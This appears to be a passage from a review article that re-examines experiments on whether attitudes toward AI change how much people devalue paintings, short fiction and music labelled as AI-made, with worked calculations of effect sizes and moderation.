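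### Which way the attitude effect runs

The regression for liking follows the moderation equation but uses each participant's own guess instead of an assigned label. The coefficient for the guess was −5.31. Its interaction with positive attitude was −1.05 (95% confidence interval −1.62 to −0.49), and its interaction with negative attitude was 0.55 (0.13 to 0.96). The corresponding coefficients for positive emotions were similar, at −4.06, −0.89 and 0.72.

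If a high score means enthusiasm for technology, the −1.05 makes the slope steeper, so enthusiasts would mark down images they think are AI-made more than other people do. Grassini and Koivisto conclude the opposite, which follows from these numbers only if a low score means enthusiasm, with 1 for "strongly agree" and 5 for "strongly disagree". They list the answer options in that order but don't report how they numbered them.

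Other researchers have scored this questionnaire in opposite directions. In *Exploring Factors Associated With Mobile Phone Behaviors and Attitudes Toward Technology*, a study of adults with alcohol use disorder, 1 meant strong agreement. In *Formative Perceptions of a Digital Pill System to Measure Adherence*, a study of a system for checking whether heart patients take their medicine, 5 meant strong agreement.

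Two details suggest that the scoring was reversed, with low scores meaning agreement. First, participants averaged 2.21 on positive attitude. If high scores meant agreement, British adults who take online surveys would mostly reject favourable statements about technology, which is hard to believe. Reversing the scores gives an average of 3.79, much closer to the 4.25 in *Evaluating Use and Attitudes Towards Social Media and ICT for Portuguese youth*. Second, Grassini and Koivisto write that enthusiasts liked the pictures more in general, but the coefficient for that relation is negative (−2.71), as it would be if low scores meant a more positive attitude.

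In a separate analysis of the guesses, the researchers interpret another negative coefficient, −2.17, as showing that enthusiasts were less inclined to attribute human-made images to AI. That reading requires high scores to mean enthusiasm, which counts against reversed scoring, and the two interpretations cannot both be right. Reversed scoring is still more likely overall, but only the raw data, which the researchers have posted online, could confirm it.

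The discussion of openness to experience, a personality trait, also contradicts the results. Grassini and Koivisto had predicted that open people would judge supposed AI art more harshly, and their coefficient (−0.51) shows a slightly larger drop in liking among them. Yet in the discussion they treat the prediction as wrong and describe open people as more accepting of AI images, so the study's coefficients are a safer guide than its discussion.

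### How large the attitude effect is

Readers need to know the units to judge the size of the effect. The drop of 5.31 can't be for each point on the guessing slider, because a guess 20 points higher would then lower liking by 106 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers must have rescaled the guesses, most likely into standard deviations.

They seem to have rescaled the questionnaire scores in the same way. In their parallel analysis of personality, empathy scores had a standard deviation of 14, while scores for the other traits had standard deviations between 1.2 and 1.6. Yet the coefficient for empathy has about the same standard error (1.03) as the coefficients for the other traits (0.91 to 1.04). That would be very unlikely unless all the scores were expressed in standard deviations.

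On this assumption, the table shows how far liking drops when a participant's guess moves one standard deviation toward AI.

| Attitude toward technology | Drop if low scores mean enthusiasm | Drop if high scores mean enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| one standard deviation more favourable than average | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| average | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| one standard deviation less favourable than average | 6.4 | 4.3 |

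A difference of one standard deviation in positive attitude changed the drop in ratings by about a fifth, and the same difference in negative attitude changed it by about a tenth. Even clear enthusiasts therefore gave lower ratings to pictures they thought were AI-made. Creative identity, or how central creativity is to a person's view of themselves, had a slightly larger effect (−1.26), and the drop was steeper for people who scored higher on it.

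Even if the scoring were settled, this result would have two possible explanations. Technology enthusiasts may lower their ratings less when they think a picture is AI-made. Or they may be less likely to guess that a picture they dislike is AI-made, in which case their attitude affects the guess and not the rating. When people guess the source themselves, both explanations produce the same coefficient.

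### The label penalty depends on how people look

Assigning labels at random removes this ambiguity. For *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated 200 paintings with Gemini 3 Pro Image and used only the 94 that people could not reliably identify as AI-made when shown beside human paintings. In their first experiment, 65 people rated pairs of these paintings, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. Each painting had each label equally often across participants. Average liking on a seven-point scale was 0.42 points lower under the AI label (4.87) than under the human label (5.29).

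The second experiment varied how 126 students looked at the paintings. One group saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and rated it on first impression. The other group looked for at least five seconds and thought about the painting's meaning. The penalty was 0.11 in the quick group and 0.45 in the reflective group. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly when people reflect on a work. But the reflective group was also told to consider the "intended creative meaning", which draws attention to whoever made the painting, while the quick group was told to judge visual appeal. The difference may come from these instructions as well as from the time people had to think.

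In the third experiment, 67 of 127 participants read a description of about 30 words beside each painting. It pointed out visible features and suggested a possible meaning, but didn't mention who or what made the painting. The penalty for the AI label was 0.40 points without descriptions and 0.12 with them. The descriptions raised liking for AI-labelled paintings by 0.52 points and for human-labelled ones by 0.24.

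Wang and colleagues argue that the descriptions shrank the penalty by making AI-labelled paintings more interesting. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the penalty shrank. Their analysis of interest covered only AI-labelled paintings, so it cannot show why the difference between the two labels changed. The penalty in interest ratings also fell, from 0.31 to 0.15, but that change was not statistically significant.

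A short text removed 70% of the penalty, while in Grassini and Koivisto's study, a difference of one standard deviation in attitude toward technology changed the drop in liking by a fifth. The designs are too different for an exact comparison, but the viewing situation can clearly matter a lot. Wang and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so we cannot tell whether the descriptions worked mainly on sceptics or on people who already liked AI.

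### A label experiment with the ATTARI-12

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether attitude toward AI changes how much an AI label lowers a picture's ratings in *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026). In the first of their five main experiments, 60 Chinese students filled in the ATTARI-12 and then rated 80 AI-made paintings from 1 to 9 for creativity, aesthetic value, delicacy and how much they liked them. Half the paintings were labelled "Created by AI", and half had the names of invented painters. The students gave higher ratings on all four questions to the paintings labelled as human work.

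The researchers then calculated each student's penalty by subtracting the average rating for AI-labelled paintings from the average for human-labelled ones. In terms of the moderation equation,

penalty = −b1 − b3 × attitude

The coefficient b2 drops out, so a habit of rating everything highly cannot produce the result. Students with more favourable attitudes had smaller penalties on all four questions. With 60 people, a correlation must be at least 0.25 to be statistically significant, so attitude probably accounted for at least 6% of the variation in each penalty. It may have accounted for much more, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

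The students answered the attitude questions first, so the paintings could not influence their answers. But because they saw the AI labels right after answering 12 questions about AI, they could easily have guessed the purpose of the study. Someone who had agreed that AI will make the world better might have felt some pressure to be fair to AI paintings. A week's gap between the questionnaire and the ratings would reduce this problem.

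Every student also saw the same label on each painting. Zhang and colleagues checked that another group of 62 people, who saw no labels, rated the two sets equally. This rules out a difference in average appeal, but students who like AI might have preferred the particular paintings in the AI-labelled set. Swapping the labels for half the students, as Wang and colleagues did, would have ruled that out.

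Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to manipulating an attitude. They told 120 students that a company was considering an AI painting system. Some students read that it would help the company's artists, and others that it would replace them. Students then chose one picture from each of several pairs, in which one picture was supposedly by an employee and the other by AI. Those who had read about replacement chose the AI picture less often, whether they were asked about creativity, beauty, delicacy or preference. This suggests that concern about AI can cause harsher responses to it. But students in that group also believed that artists could lose their jobs if the AI did well, so some may have chosen the employee's picture to support the artists, whatever they thought of the pictures.

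The penalty also depended on what the AI had supposedly made and how. Students rated paintings as more creative when the label credited "SuperPainter", an invented system described as taking 30 to 40 minutes over each picture, than when it credited an ordinary AI, although they did not like them significantly more. When the team replaced paintings with ideas for using scientific materials, the AI label had no significant effect on how novel or useful people found the ideas. If most people do not penalise scientific ideas credited to AI, there is little penalty for a favourable attitude toward AI to reduce.

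### A label experiment with the GAAIS

Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, showed 92 American students 24 paintings of Bible scenes made with the image generator DALL-E 2. They told a random half of them that students in a college course had made the paintings, and told the other half the truth. The researchers chose religious art because they expected people to see faith as especially human. After viewing all the paintings, participants answered 11 questions about the set as a whole and filled in the GAAIS.

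The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.12 under the human label (standard deviation 0.80) and 4.47 under the AI label (0.97). The article gives the effect size, Cohen's d, as 0.22, which would usually count as small. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and with equal groups the published figures give

d = (5.12 − 4.47) / √[(0.80² + 0.97²) / 2] = 0.65 / 0.89 = 0.73

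The reported t-value of 3.52 gives the same answer. The printed 0.22 is about the size of the standard error of d, so the researchers may have copied the wrong column from their software. The error matters for anyone combining studies, because the label effect was more than three times as large as the article reports.

The correlations between GAAIS scores and ratings differed between the groups. As usual, high scores on the negative subscale mean fewer concerns.

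| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive GAAIS | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| Negative GAAIS | −0.37 | 0.03 |

Attitude toward AI was almost unrelated to ratings of paintings labelled as AI-made, but people who liked AI gave lower ratings to paintings labelled as human-made. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that knowing they were looking at AI art helped people judge the paintings separately from the technology. This does not explain why people who like AI would rate art students' work lower.

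The researchers reported these correlations without testing for moderation, but the published figures allow a rough test. For each extra point on the positive subscale, ratings were 0.61 lower under the human label and 0.16 lower under the AI label. The difference, about 0.45, is the moderation coefficient b3. The penalty would then be about 0.96 for people one standard deviation below the average attitude and 0.34 for people one standard deviation above it. But the standard error of b3 is about 0.26, so the result is not statistically significant (p is about 0.09), and the data are consistent with either a strong moderating effect or none.

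If the effect is real, people who like AI show a smaller penalty because they give lower ratings to supposedly human paintings, not because they give higher ratings to AI paintings. Their predicted rating under the AI label was 4.36, slightly below the 4.58 predicted for people who dislike AI. A small penalty therefore does not imply a high opinion of AI art. Zhang and colleagues' penalty scores cannot show whether a small penalty reflects higher ratings of AI art or lower ratings of human art, because they record only the difference between the labels.

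Religion may explain a small part of the pattern. In the human-label group, students who were more religious liked the Bible paintings more and viewed AI less favourably. Adjusting for religiosity weakens the correlation from −0.51 to about −0.43. The rest may be chance, since each group had only 46 people. Repeating the experiment with non-religious pictures and several hundred people would show whether the pattern holds.

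### What eye movements add to ratings

On both attitude scales and picture ratings, people can choose answers that make them look fair or consistent. Measures that do not ask for an opinion, often called implicit measures, avoid some of this problem. Eye trackers record where people look, for how long and in what order, and a habit of choosing high numbers cannot affect these records.

Zhou and Kawabata (2023), in *Eyes can tell*, tracked the eyes of 34 Japanese students as they looked at 20 human-made and 20 AI-made landscapes for 20 seconds each. Afterwards the students rated the paintings and then guessed who had made each one. They had looked at paintings for about 14 seconds on average, and 331 milliseconds longer at those they later attributed to humans. Their ratings of beauty and liking did not differ significantly between paintings they attributed to humans and those they attributed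 to AI. Zhou and Kawabata conclude that people have an implicit bias against AI art that their ratings do not show.

The procedure makes this conclusion doubtful. During the viewing, students did not know that some paintings were AI-made, so a bias against AI could affect their gaze only if they suspected it. They may instead have looked longer at paintings with more to see, and later thought those paintings more likely to be human-made. The guess came last, so its causal role is as unclear here as in the study by Grassini and Koivisto. Neither the number nor the average length of fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, differed with the guess.

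Cunningham and colleagues tested the same idea with assigned labels. Their participants saw each painting for ten seconds and knew its supposed source throughout. The label did not significantly affect any of seven measures, including the number, length and spread of fixations, blinking and pupil size. Total looking time was about 8.2 seconds per painting in both groups.

This result is strong evidence against a large effect of the label on looking time, but not against a small one. The difference between the groups has a margin of error of about a quarter of a second per painting. The Japanese study's difference of a third of a second would correspond to about a sixth of a second in a ten-second viewing, which is within that margin. In an unplanned analysis, Cunningham and colleagues noticed that people seemed to look longer at faces when they believed a human had made the paintings. A study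 designed to test this could show whether the label changes which parts of a painting people look at, even if it has little effect on total looking time.

Gaze is also harder to interpret than a rating. People look longer at things they like, but also at things they find difficult to understand. If an AI label made viewers both less interested and more puzzled, the two effects could cancel out. Other implicit measures have given mixed results too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which human labels were associated with more activity in several brain areas, and another in which labels did not affect heart rate or skin conductance.

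Attitude scores predicted gaze no better than labels did. Among the 46 people who knew that the paintings were AI-made, the strongest correlation between a GAAIS subscale and an eye measure was 0.32, between positive attitude and the spread of fixations, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Viewers also had to look at each painting for ten seconds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest letting people decide which works to approach and when to move on, as they would in a gallery. A general attitude toward AI might influence those choices more than it influences eye movements during a fixed viewing time.

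## Short fiction: when attitude changes the effect of an AI label

The experiments with labelled paintings did not settle whether people who like AI penalise AI-labelled work less. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested this with short fiction. They found no reliable average penalty for stories labelled as AI-written, but readers who liked AI less were less willing to recommend those stories. This link with attitude is less secure than its p-value suggests, and other studies of labelled text have not found the same pattern.

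### The same stories under three author lines

In May 2025, Todasco and Cesare had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words each. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, and each read one story. A line above the story credited it to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" for a randomly chosen third of readers, and to Claude, "an AI system specialized in creative writing", for another third. The rest saw no author line. Readers rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how likely they were to recommend it, all from 1 to 7. They also estimated how long the author had spent on it.

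The researchers excluded 46 people who misremembered the author or failed a question about the plot, which left 254.

| Author line | Readers | Average of the four ratings | Willingness to recommend | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77 | 4.72 | 4.31 | 148 minutes |
| AI | 83 | 4.52 | 3.98 | 6 minutes |
| None | 94 | 4.37 | 3.84 | 75 minutes |

The times are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large guesses. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. Todasco and Cesare had expected the stories without an author line to score between the other two groups, but those stories scored lowest.

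This is weak evidence that labels do not matter. Stories with the human label scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the combined rating than stories with the AI label, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. The true effect of the AI label could therefore be anything from a slight benefit to a fairly large penalty.

### Label effects in larger studies of prose and poetry

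Larger studies have found penalties within that range. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of the exercises. For each pair of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, 556 people chose the one that better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

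People chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. The label effect is the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the last two figures, or 0.28 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. This is nearly twice the 7.5-point drop caused by correct labels, because swapping changes the labels on both passages. The human label also named Queneau, so his reputation may have contributed to the effect. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges.

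One exercise, writing a lipogram, suggests that labels matter less when readers can check quality for themselves. A lipogram avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Six of 33 people chose that version when it was labeled as human-written, and 12 of 31 chose it when it was labeled as AI-written. The samples were small, but the human label did not appear to make people overlook the mistakes.

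Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found that people persistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it. The evidence came from 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. In PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Raj explains that the text stayed the same and only its supposed author changed. Given this much evidence, the study of 254 readers probably found no significant penalty because its sample was small. Readers may also have grown used to AI writing by 2025, but that study is too small to show this.

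The poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed also had 466 readers who were told the author, either a named poet or an AI program. The label changed ratings by about as much as the gap, among readers who saw no label, between poems they thought were human-written and poems they thought were AI-written. A study of Czech poetry, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), found that readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-written, although, as with pictures, they gave higher ratings on average to the poems that AI had actually written.

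### Perceived effort

The labels changed readers' estimates of the writing time far more than their ratings. Readers thought J. Taylor had spent about 23 times as long on the story as Claude had. This could matter because of the effort heuristic, the tendency to judge a work's quality by how much labour seems to have gone into it. Todasco and Cesare predicted that, among readers of AI-labelled stories, those who thought the writing took longer would enjoy the story more. Enjoyment did correlate with the logarithm of estimated time, with a coefficient of 0.37 under the AI label and 0.33 in each of the other groups.

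If perceived effort caused enjoyment, the AI label should have lowered enjoyment considerably, but it did not. Todasco and Cesare examined this with a mediation analysis, which divides the label's effect into a part that passes through perceived effort and a remainder. For the story *The Endless Summer*, the part through effort was −0.99 points and the remainder was +1.11. Taken literally, these figures mean that readers who believed Claude and J. Taylor had worked equally long would have enjoyed the story over a point more under Claude's name.

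Enjoyment more likely affects the time estimates than the reverse. A reader who loves a story may assume it took a lot of work, which would produce the correlation within each group even if perceived effort had no influence on enjoyment. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the perceived effort, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. They suggest that future studies manipulate perceived effort directly. The painting experiment with the slow "SuperPainter" did something close to this. Students rated SuperPainter's pictures as more creative but did not like them significantly more.

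### A worked example of moderation

Readers also rated how positive they felt about AI in general, from 1 to 5. Todasco and Cesare converted these ratings into standard deviations from the average and found that attitude predicted recommendations differently under the three author lines, F(2, 246) = 5.19, p = .006. Allowing a separate slope for each author line explained 4% of the variation left over by the rest of the model (partial eta squared = .040).

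For each standard deviation of attitude, willingness to recommend rose by 1.17 points under the AI label and by 0.39 under the human label. The difference between these slopes, 0.78, is the moderation coefficient b3. With the group averages from the first table, the moderation equation becomes

recommendation = 4.31 − 0.33 × label + 0.39 × attitude + 0.78 × (label × attitude)

where label is 0 for human and 1 for AI. It gives these predictions:

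| Attitude toward AI | Human label | AI label | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| one standard deviation below average | 3.92 | 2.81 | −1.11 |
| average | 4.31 | 3.98 | −0.33 |
| one standard deviation above average | 4.70 | 5.15 | +0.45 |

The calculation uses the raw group averages as predictions for readers with an average attitude toward AI. This is exact only if the groups had the same average attitude and the same mix of stories. Random assignment makes that roughly true. If readers in the AI group had attitudes 0.1 standard deviations more positive than average, for example, the values in the AI column would be about 0.12 points too high.

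A small average effect can therefore result from large responses in opposite directions. Suppose half of the readers were in the top row of the table and half in the bottom row. The average gap would be only −0.33, although one half rated AI-labelled stories 1.1 points lower than human-labelled ones and the other half rated them almost half a point higher. The average also depends on who takes part. The predicted gap is zero for people whose attitude is 0.42 standard deviations above the average, so a sample with that mean attitude would show no average label effect. Two studies could find different average penalties just because one recruited more people who like AI.

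The evidence for a penalty among critics of AI is much stronger than for a bonus among enthusiasts. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of roughly 0.36 for the gaps in the top and bottom rows. The gap of −1.11 among critics is about three standard errors from zero, but the gap of +0.45 among enthusiasts is only slightly more than one. These figures fit Todasco and Cesare's reported result that the preference for human-labelled stories disappeared among readers who liked AI. Their later remark that subgroups "move in opposite directions" goes further than the data support.

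People who liked AI were more willing to recommend the stories under either label, especially the AI label. This also differs from the experiment with Bible paintings, where people who liked AI gave lower ratings to supposedly human work.

### How secure the result is

The study's three hypotheses did not include moderation by attitude, although the introduction mentions it as a question. The article reports the test for only one of the four ratings. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests. If the researchers tested all four ratings, the threshold would be .0125, and the result would still pass. But they also asked how familiar readers were with AI. If they tested familiarity as a moderator too, there would be eight tests and a threshold of .00625, almost exactly the p-value they found.

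The other three ratings could help to show whether the result is due to chance. Readers who gave a high rating on one question usually did so on all four (alpha was 0.918), so if attitude really moderates recommendations, it should usually moderate the other ratings too. A real effect could still be limited to recommendations, because recommending a story means vouching for it, and a person who dislikes AI might privately enjoy a story but not want to promote it. The data are public, so other researchers can check the other ratings.

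Todasco and Cesare measured attitude with a single question. Random error in a single-question measure usually makes it harder to detect whether attitude changes the label's effect, so that error is unlikely to have produced their result.

The exclusions are a more serious problem. Of the 300 readers, 43 misremembered the author, though 42 of them answered the plot question correctly. This mistake was most common among people who read *Firefly Summer* under the human label, at 27% compared with 12% in the other groups. Some of them may have decided that the story sounded like AI and answered accordingly. If they also disliked it, removing them would raise the ratings for human-labelled stories. The readers who remained in that group did report the highest enjoyment, 5.44 compared with 4.62 to 5.00 in the other five groups.

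Such exclusions could also exaggerate how much attitude changes the label's effect. People who dislike AI may be quicker to suspect it. If those who suspected it dropped out of the human-label group, the remaining people who dislike AI would be those who believed J. Taylor wrote the story and liked it more. Attitude would then appear to matter less under the human label than it really does. Researchers could avoid this problem by analysing all 300 people according to the label they saw, whether or not they remembered it.

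The estimate of 0.78 is also probably too high. Todasco and Cesare write that their sample could detect effects with an eta squared of about .04, which is the size of the moderation they found. With a sample that size, a smaller true effect would reach significance mostly when chance had inflated the estimate.

### When readers reported their attitudes

The abstract describes readers' attitudes as "prior", but the method section does not state whether readers reported them before or after reading the story. The order matters because a story under Claude's name could raise or lower a reader's opinion of AI, while one under J. Taylor's name gives no reason to change it.

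If readers answered the attitude question last, a good or bad story labelled as AI-written could have changed what they thought of AI. This alone could make attitude and recommendation more closely related under the AI label than under the human label, as Todasco and Cesare found, even if readers' earlier attitudes had no influence on their ratings. If earlier attitudes did influence the ratings, a publisher could use them to predict who will reject an AI-labelled story.

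Comparing the spread of attitudes in the two groups might help show whether the stories changed them. If they did, attitudes should probably vary more in the AI-label group than in the human-label group, because some readers would have become more positive and others more negative. The questionnaire would show the order in which the questions were asked.

### Studies that measured attitudes more fully

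The closest comparison is an earlier pair of experiments reported in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022), which measured how absorbed people became in longer stories, all written by humans. In the second experiment, 489 Americans first completed a 12-item attitude scale, apparently an early version of the ATTARI-12. Before reading a story, they were then told that either a human or an AI had written it. The AI label reduced absorption by 0.44 standard deviations. Attitude did not significantly change this effect (b3 = 0.14, standard error 0.13, p = .282).

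This experiment asked about attitudes first, and it also had a larger sample and a much more reliable scale (alpha = 0.95). When b3 is expressed in standard deviations of the outcome so that the two studies can be compared, it is about 0.11 for absorption (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31) and about 0.43 for recommendation (roughly 0.16 to 0.71). The intervals overlap, so a true value of around 0.2 could have produced both results. Attitude would then change the penalty, but much less than the worked example suggests.

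The effect of the AI label also depended on the type of story. The label reduced absorption by 0.45 standard deviations for stories about everyday life and by a non-significant 0.17 for science fiction. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers find AI a more believable author of stories about a technological future. A reader's general opinion of AI cannot predict this difference, because that opinion is the same whichever story they read.

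In the first experiment, 325 German speakers rated their willingness to share the story with others, a question close to Todasco and Cesare's. The AI label had no significant effect on willingness to share, and neither enthusiasm for technology nor openness to experience changed the label's effect. But average willingness was only 1.79 out of 5, so the label had little room to lower it.

*Value attributed to text-based archives generated by artificial intelligence* (Darda, Carre and Cross, 2023) found that attitude was related to ratings in general, with no sign that it changed the response to AI texts. The 228 participants saw 30 texts in the style of nineteenth-century Scottish crime reports. Half were authentic, and GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. The texts were unlabelled, and participants guessed which ones came from AI. They valued the texts they attributed to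 AI 0.17 points less on a five-point scale. People with higher positive GAAIS scores valued all the texts more, whether they thought a human or an AI had written them, while negative subscale scores did not predict ratings. A habit of giving high ratings could explain the link with positive scores. Darda and colleagues had not planned the sample size to test moderation by attitude, so they may have missed a modest effect.

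Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, did find significant moderation (p = .0029), but in the opposite direction. They had 183 adults rate 30 short anti-vaping messages, half from Twitter users and half from a language model. About half the participants saw accurate source labels, and the rest saw none. Among people with few concerns about AI, the labels raised ratings of human messages by 0.34 points but of AI messages by only 0.17, so AI messages fell relative to human ones. Among people with many concerns, the labels lowered ratings of human messages by 0.20 and of AI messages by 0.14, so AI messages rose slightly relative to human ones.

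Lim and Schmälzle suggest that people who worry about AI read the messages more carefully. A simpler possibility is that the researchers interpreted the attitude scores backwards. They describe high scores on the negative GAAIS subscale as more negative attitudes, but the official scoring gives high scores to people with fewer concerns. If they followed the official scoring, the result would be in the expected direction. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the messages, so the labels may have affected their answers.

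When participants instead chose the five best messages, attitude did not significantly change the effect of the labels. The estimated reductions in the choice of AI messages were similar at low, moderate and high levels of concern (0.42, 0.51 and 0.62). Lim and Schmälzle report that labels reduced the choice of AI messages among people with moderate concerns. Only that estimate was significant, because estimates are most precise near the average.

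Todasco and Cesare cite a 2024 experiment by Angelica Lermann Henestrosa and Joachim Kimmerle as earlier evidence that beliefs about AI can shape judgements of a text. The experiment measured attitudes toward wolves, so it provides no evidence about attitudes toward AI. In January 2022, 734 German speakers read an article by GPT-3 about the spread of wolves in Germany. Those who thought a journalist had written it found it more credible than those who thought an AI had (d = 0.36) and were slightly more willing to recommend it (d = 0.20). People who liked wolves more also found the article more credible, but only when they thought a journalist had written it. The original paper is reprinted in Henestrosa's dissertation, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025).

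The same dissertation includes two surveys of about 1,000 Germans each, from 2022 and 2023, which did measure attitudes toward AI. General attitudes toward AI, along with narrower attitudes toward automatic text generation and ChatGPT, helped predict whether people intended to read AI-written texts in future. The surveys recorded stated intentions rather than actual reading, and gave respondents no labelled text to judge.

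Researchers could test moderation more precisely by measuring how each reader's opinion changes. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated the supposed author of a text, learned what share of the text AI had written or edited, and rated the author again. Comparing each person's two ratings largely cancels out any habit of rating high or low. But readers can easily see what the researchers are testing, and those with strong opinions about AI may change their ratings to make a point.

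## Music and art: beliefs about machine creativity as predictors

People can welcome AI in general and still want little of it in the arts. Cunningham and colleagues cite Pew Research Center results in which 59% of Americans considered AI a major advance in medicine, but only 31% considered it one in art. A general attitude score cannot show that difference. Beliefs about whether machines can be creative are closer to what people judge when they rate a song or a picture, so they might predict the ratings better. The correlations found so far are somewhat larger than those for general attitude. But researchers have often asked about the belief after the rating, and some of the questions used to measure the belief are nearly the same as those used for the rating.

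### Accepting AI as creative

In a 2021 experiment by Hong, Peng and Williams, 299 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each listened to one of four AI-composed pieces, two classical and two electronic dance music. Listeners rated the piece's aesthetic appeal, creativity and craftsmanship. They then rated their agreement with three statements: that AI can be creative "on its own", that it can produce new things "by itself", and that what it produces deserves respect as creative work. Agreement correlated at 0.49 with the music rating, accounting for 24% of the variation. The correlation was similar for classical (0.50) and dance music (0.45).

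The correlation Hong and colleagues found does not establish their conclusion that people must accept AI as creative before they can value its music. Listeners gave their opinion of AI's creativity last, so enjoying a piece may have raised that opinion. The questions also overlap. One item in the music rating was that the piece included a very original musical idea, and agreeing with that about an AI's composition is close to agreeing that AI can make something new. The analysis did not compare music labelled as AI-made with music labelled as human-made, so a habit of agreeing with favourable statements could also explain part of the link.

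Jang (2023), in *Anthropomorphism, perceived learning for creation, and growth creative mindset*, put the same three statements to 505 South Koreans with no training in visual art. People who attributed intentions, emotions and free will to AI were much more likely to accept it as creative, and these attributions alone accounted for 42% of the variation in acceptance. Believing that AI learns from existing works, instead of just recombining them, accounted for another 5%. Answers to these narrow statements about creativity therefore depend heavily on a much broader belief about whether AI has something like a mind. The phrases "on its own" and "by itself" in the statements probably strengthen this dependence.

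### The same music under different labels

He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, reviewed 18 studies of how listeners respond to AI music. In the most informative studies, listeners heard identical audio under different labels, so differences in quality could not explain the results. Listeners responded less favorably to music labeled as AI-made for some kinds of music but not for others.

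Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023), in *AI composer bias*, played listeners electronic and classical excerpts, all by human composers. Listeners liked the classical excerpts less when they thought an AI had composed them, but the AI label did not consistently lower liking for the electronic ones. A possible explanation, according to He and Sun, is that people expect classical music to express human intention and virtuosity but already associate electronic music with machines. Shank and colleagues did not measure these expectations directly, though the explanation resembles the one for why an AI label mattered less for science fiction than for stories about everyday life. In another experiment in the review, Chia and colleagues played eight AI-generated pop songs to 64 people. They found no general penalty for songs labelled as AI-made, and listeners reported more positive emotion for them.

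Few of these experiments measured attitudes, but Ansani, Koehler and colleagues did in *AI performer bias* (2025). They showed 120 people two videos, with identical sound, of each of three classical piano performances. In one video a pianist pretended to play, and in the other the piano played by itself, supposedly controlled by an AI. People rated the pianist's version as more likeable, more engaging and of higher quality. The size of the difference depended on their attitudes toward AI but not on their musical expertise. Many also described differences in rhythm, tempo and dissonance that did not exist. The supposed AI may not explain the whole average difference in ratings, since a piano with nobody at it may be duller to watch. But dullness would not easily explain why the difference varied with attitudes toward AI.

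Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou instead measured the narrower belief that creativity is uniquely human. In two experiments with 50 and 372 people, listeners who thought a piece came from an AI appreciated it less and found it less emotionally intense. He and Sun report in their review that these effects were stronger among listeners who held this belief, though elsewhere they call the evidence on it only suggestive.

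A label can also affect responses other than liking. Wu and Holmes (2026) found that people imagined fewer stories while listening to instrumental pieces if they believed an AI had composed them, whether or not it had. Beliefs about AI's creativity might predict this response better than they predict enjoyment, because imagining a story may depend on thinking that someone wanted to communicate one.

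Even an opinion about the specific product can predict responses poorly if people form it without hearing the product. The University of Dayton reports three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music. Within 60 seconds of listening, people rated a song labelled as AI-made as highly as the same song labelled as human-made. But they were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse AI music, much as readers who disliked AI were unwilling to recommend stories under Claude's name.

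### General attitude and AI-generated songs

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, measured listeners' general attitude toward AI with the ATTARI-12. They generated 76 instrumental pieces with the AI systems Suno and Stable Audio and had 178 people rate 18 pieces each. They told a randomly chosen third of the listeners that AI had composed the music and another third that it came from film soundtracks. The rest had to guess whether each piece was by a human or an AI. Average liking on a five-point scale was 2.87 with the AI label, 3.15 with the soundtrack label and 2.89 among those who guessed.

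ATTARI-12 scores correlated at 0.37 with average liking across all three groups, accounting for 14% of the variation. Attitude did not significantly change the effect of the label. (The article reports p-values below .001 for this test, which would mean the opposite, so the "less than" sign is probably a misprint.) So people who liked AI more seem to have liked the music more, even when they believed it came from films.

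This is hard to explain as an effect of attitude on responses to AI. Listeners in the soundtrack group answered the ATTARI-12 before learning where the music came from, so unless they suspected AI, their opinion of AI should not have influenced their ratings of the music, or vice versa. A habit of agreeing with statements is also an unlikely cause, because the ATTARI-12's balanced items cancel it out. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the scale may pick up a wider openness to technology, or that listeners heard signs of AI in the music. Mood is another possibility, since people prone to anxiety and low mood liked the music less.

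However, the link may have been stronger in some groups than in others. With about 60 people in each group, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference between a correlation of 0.37 under the AI label and a correlation of zero under the soundtrack label.

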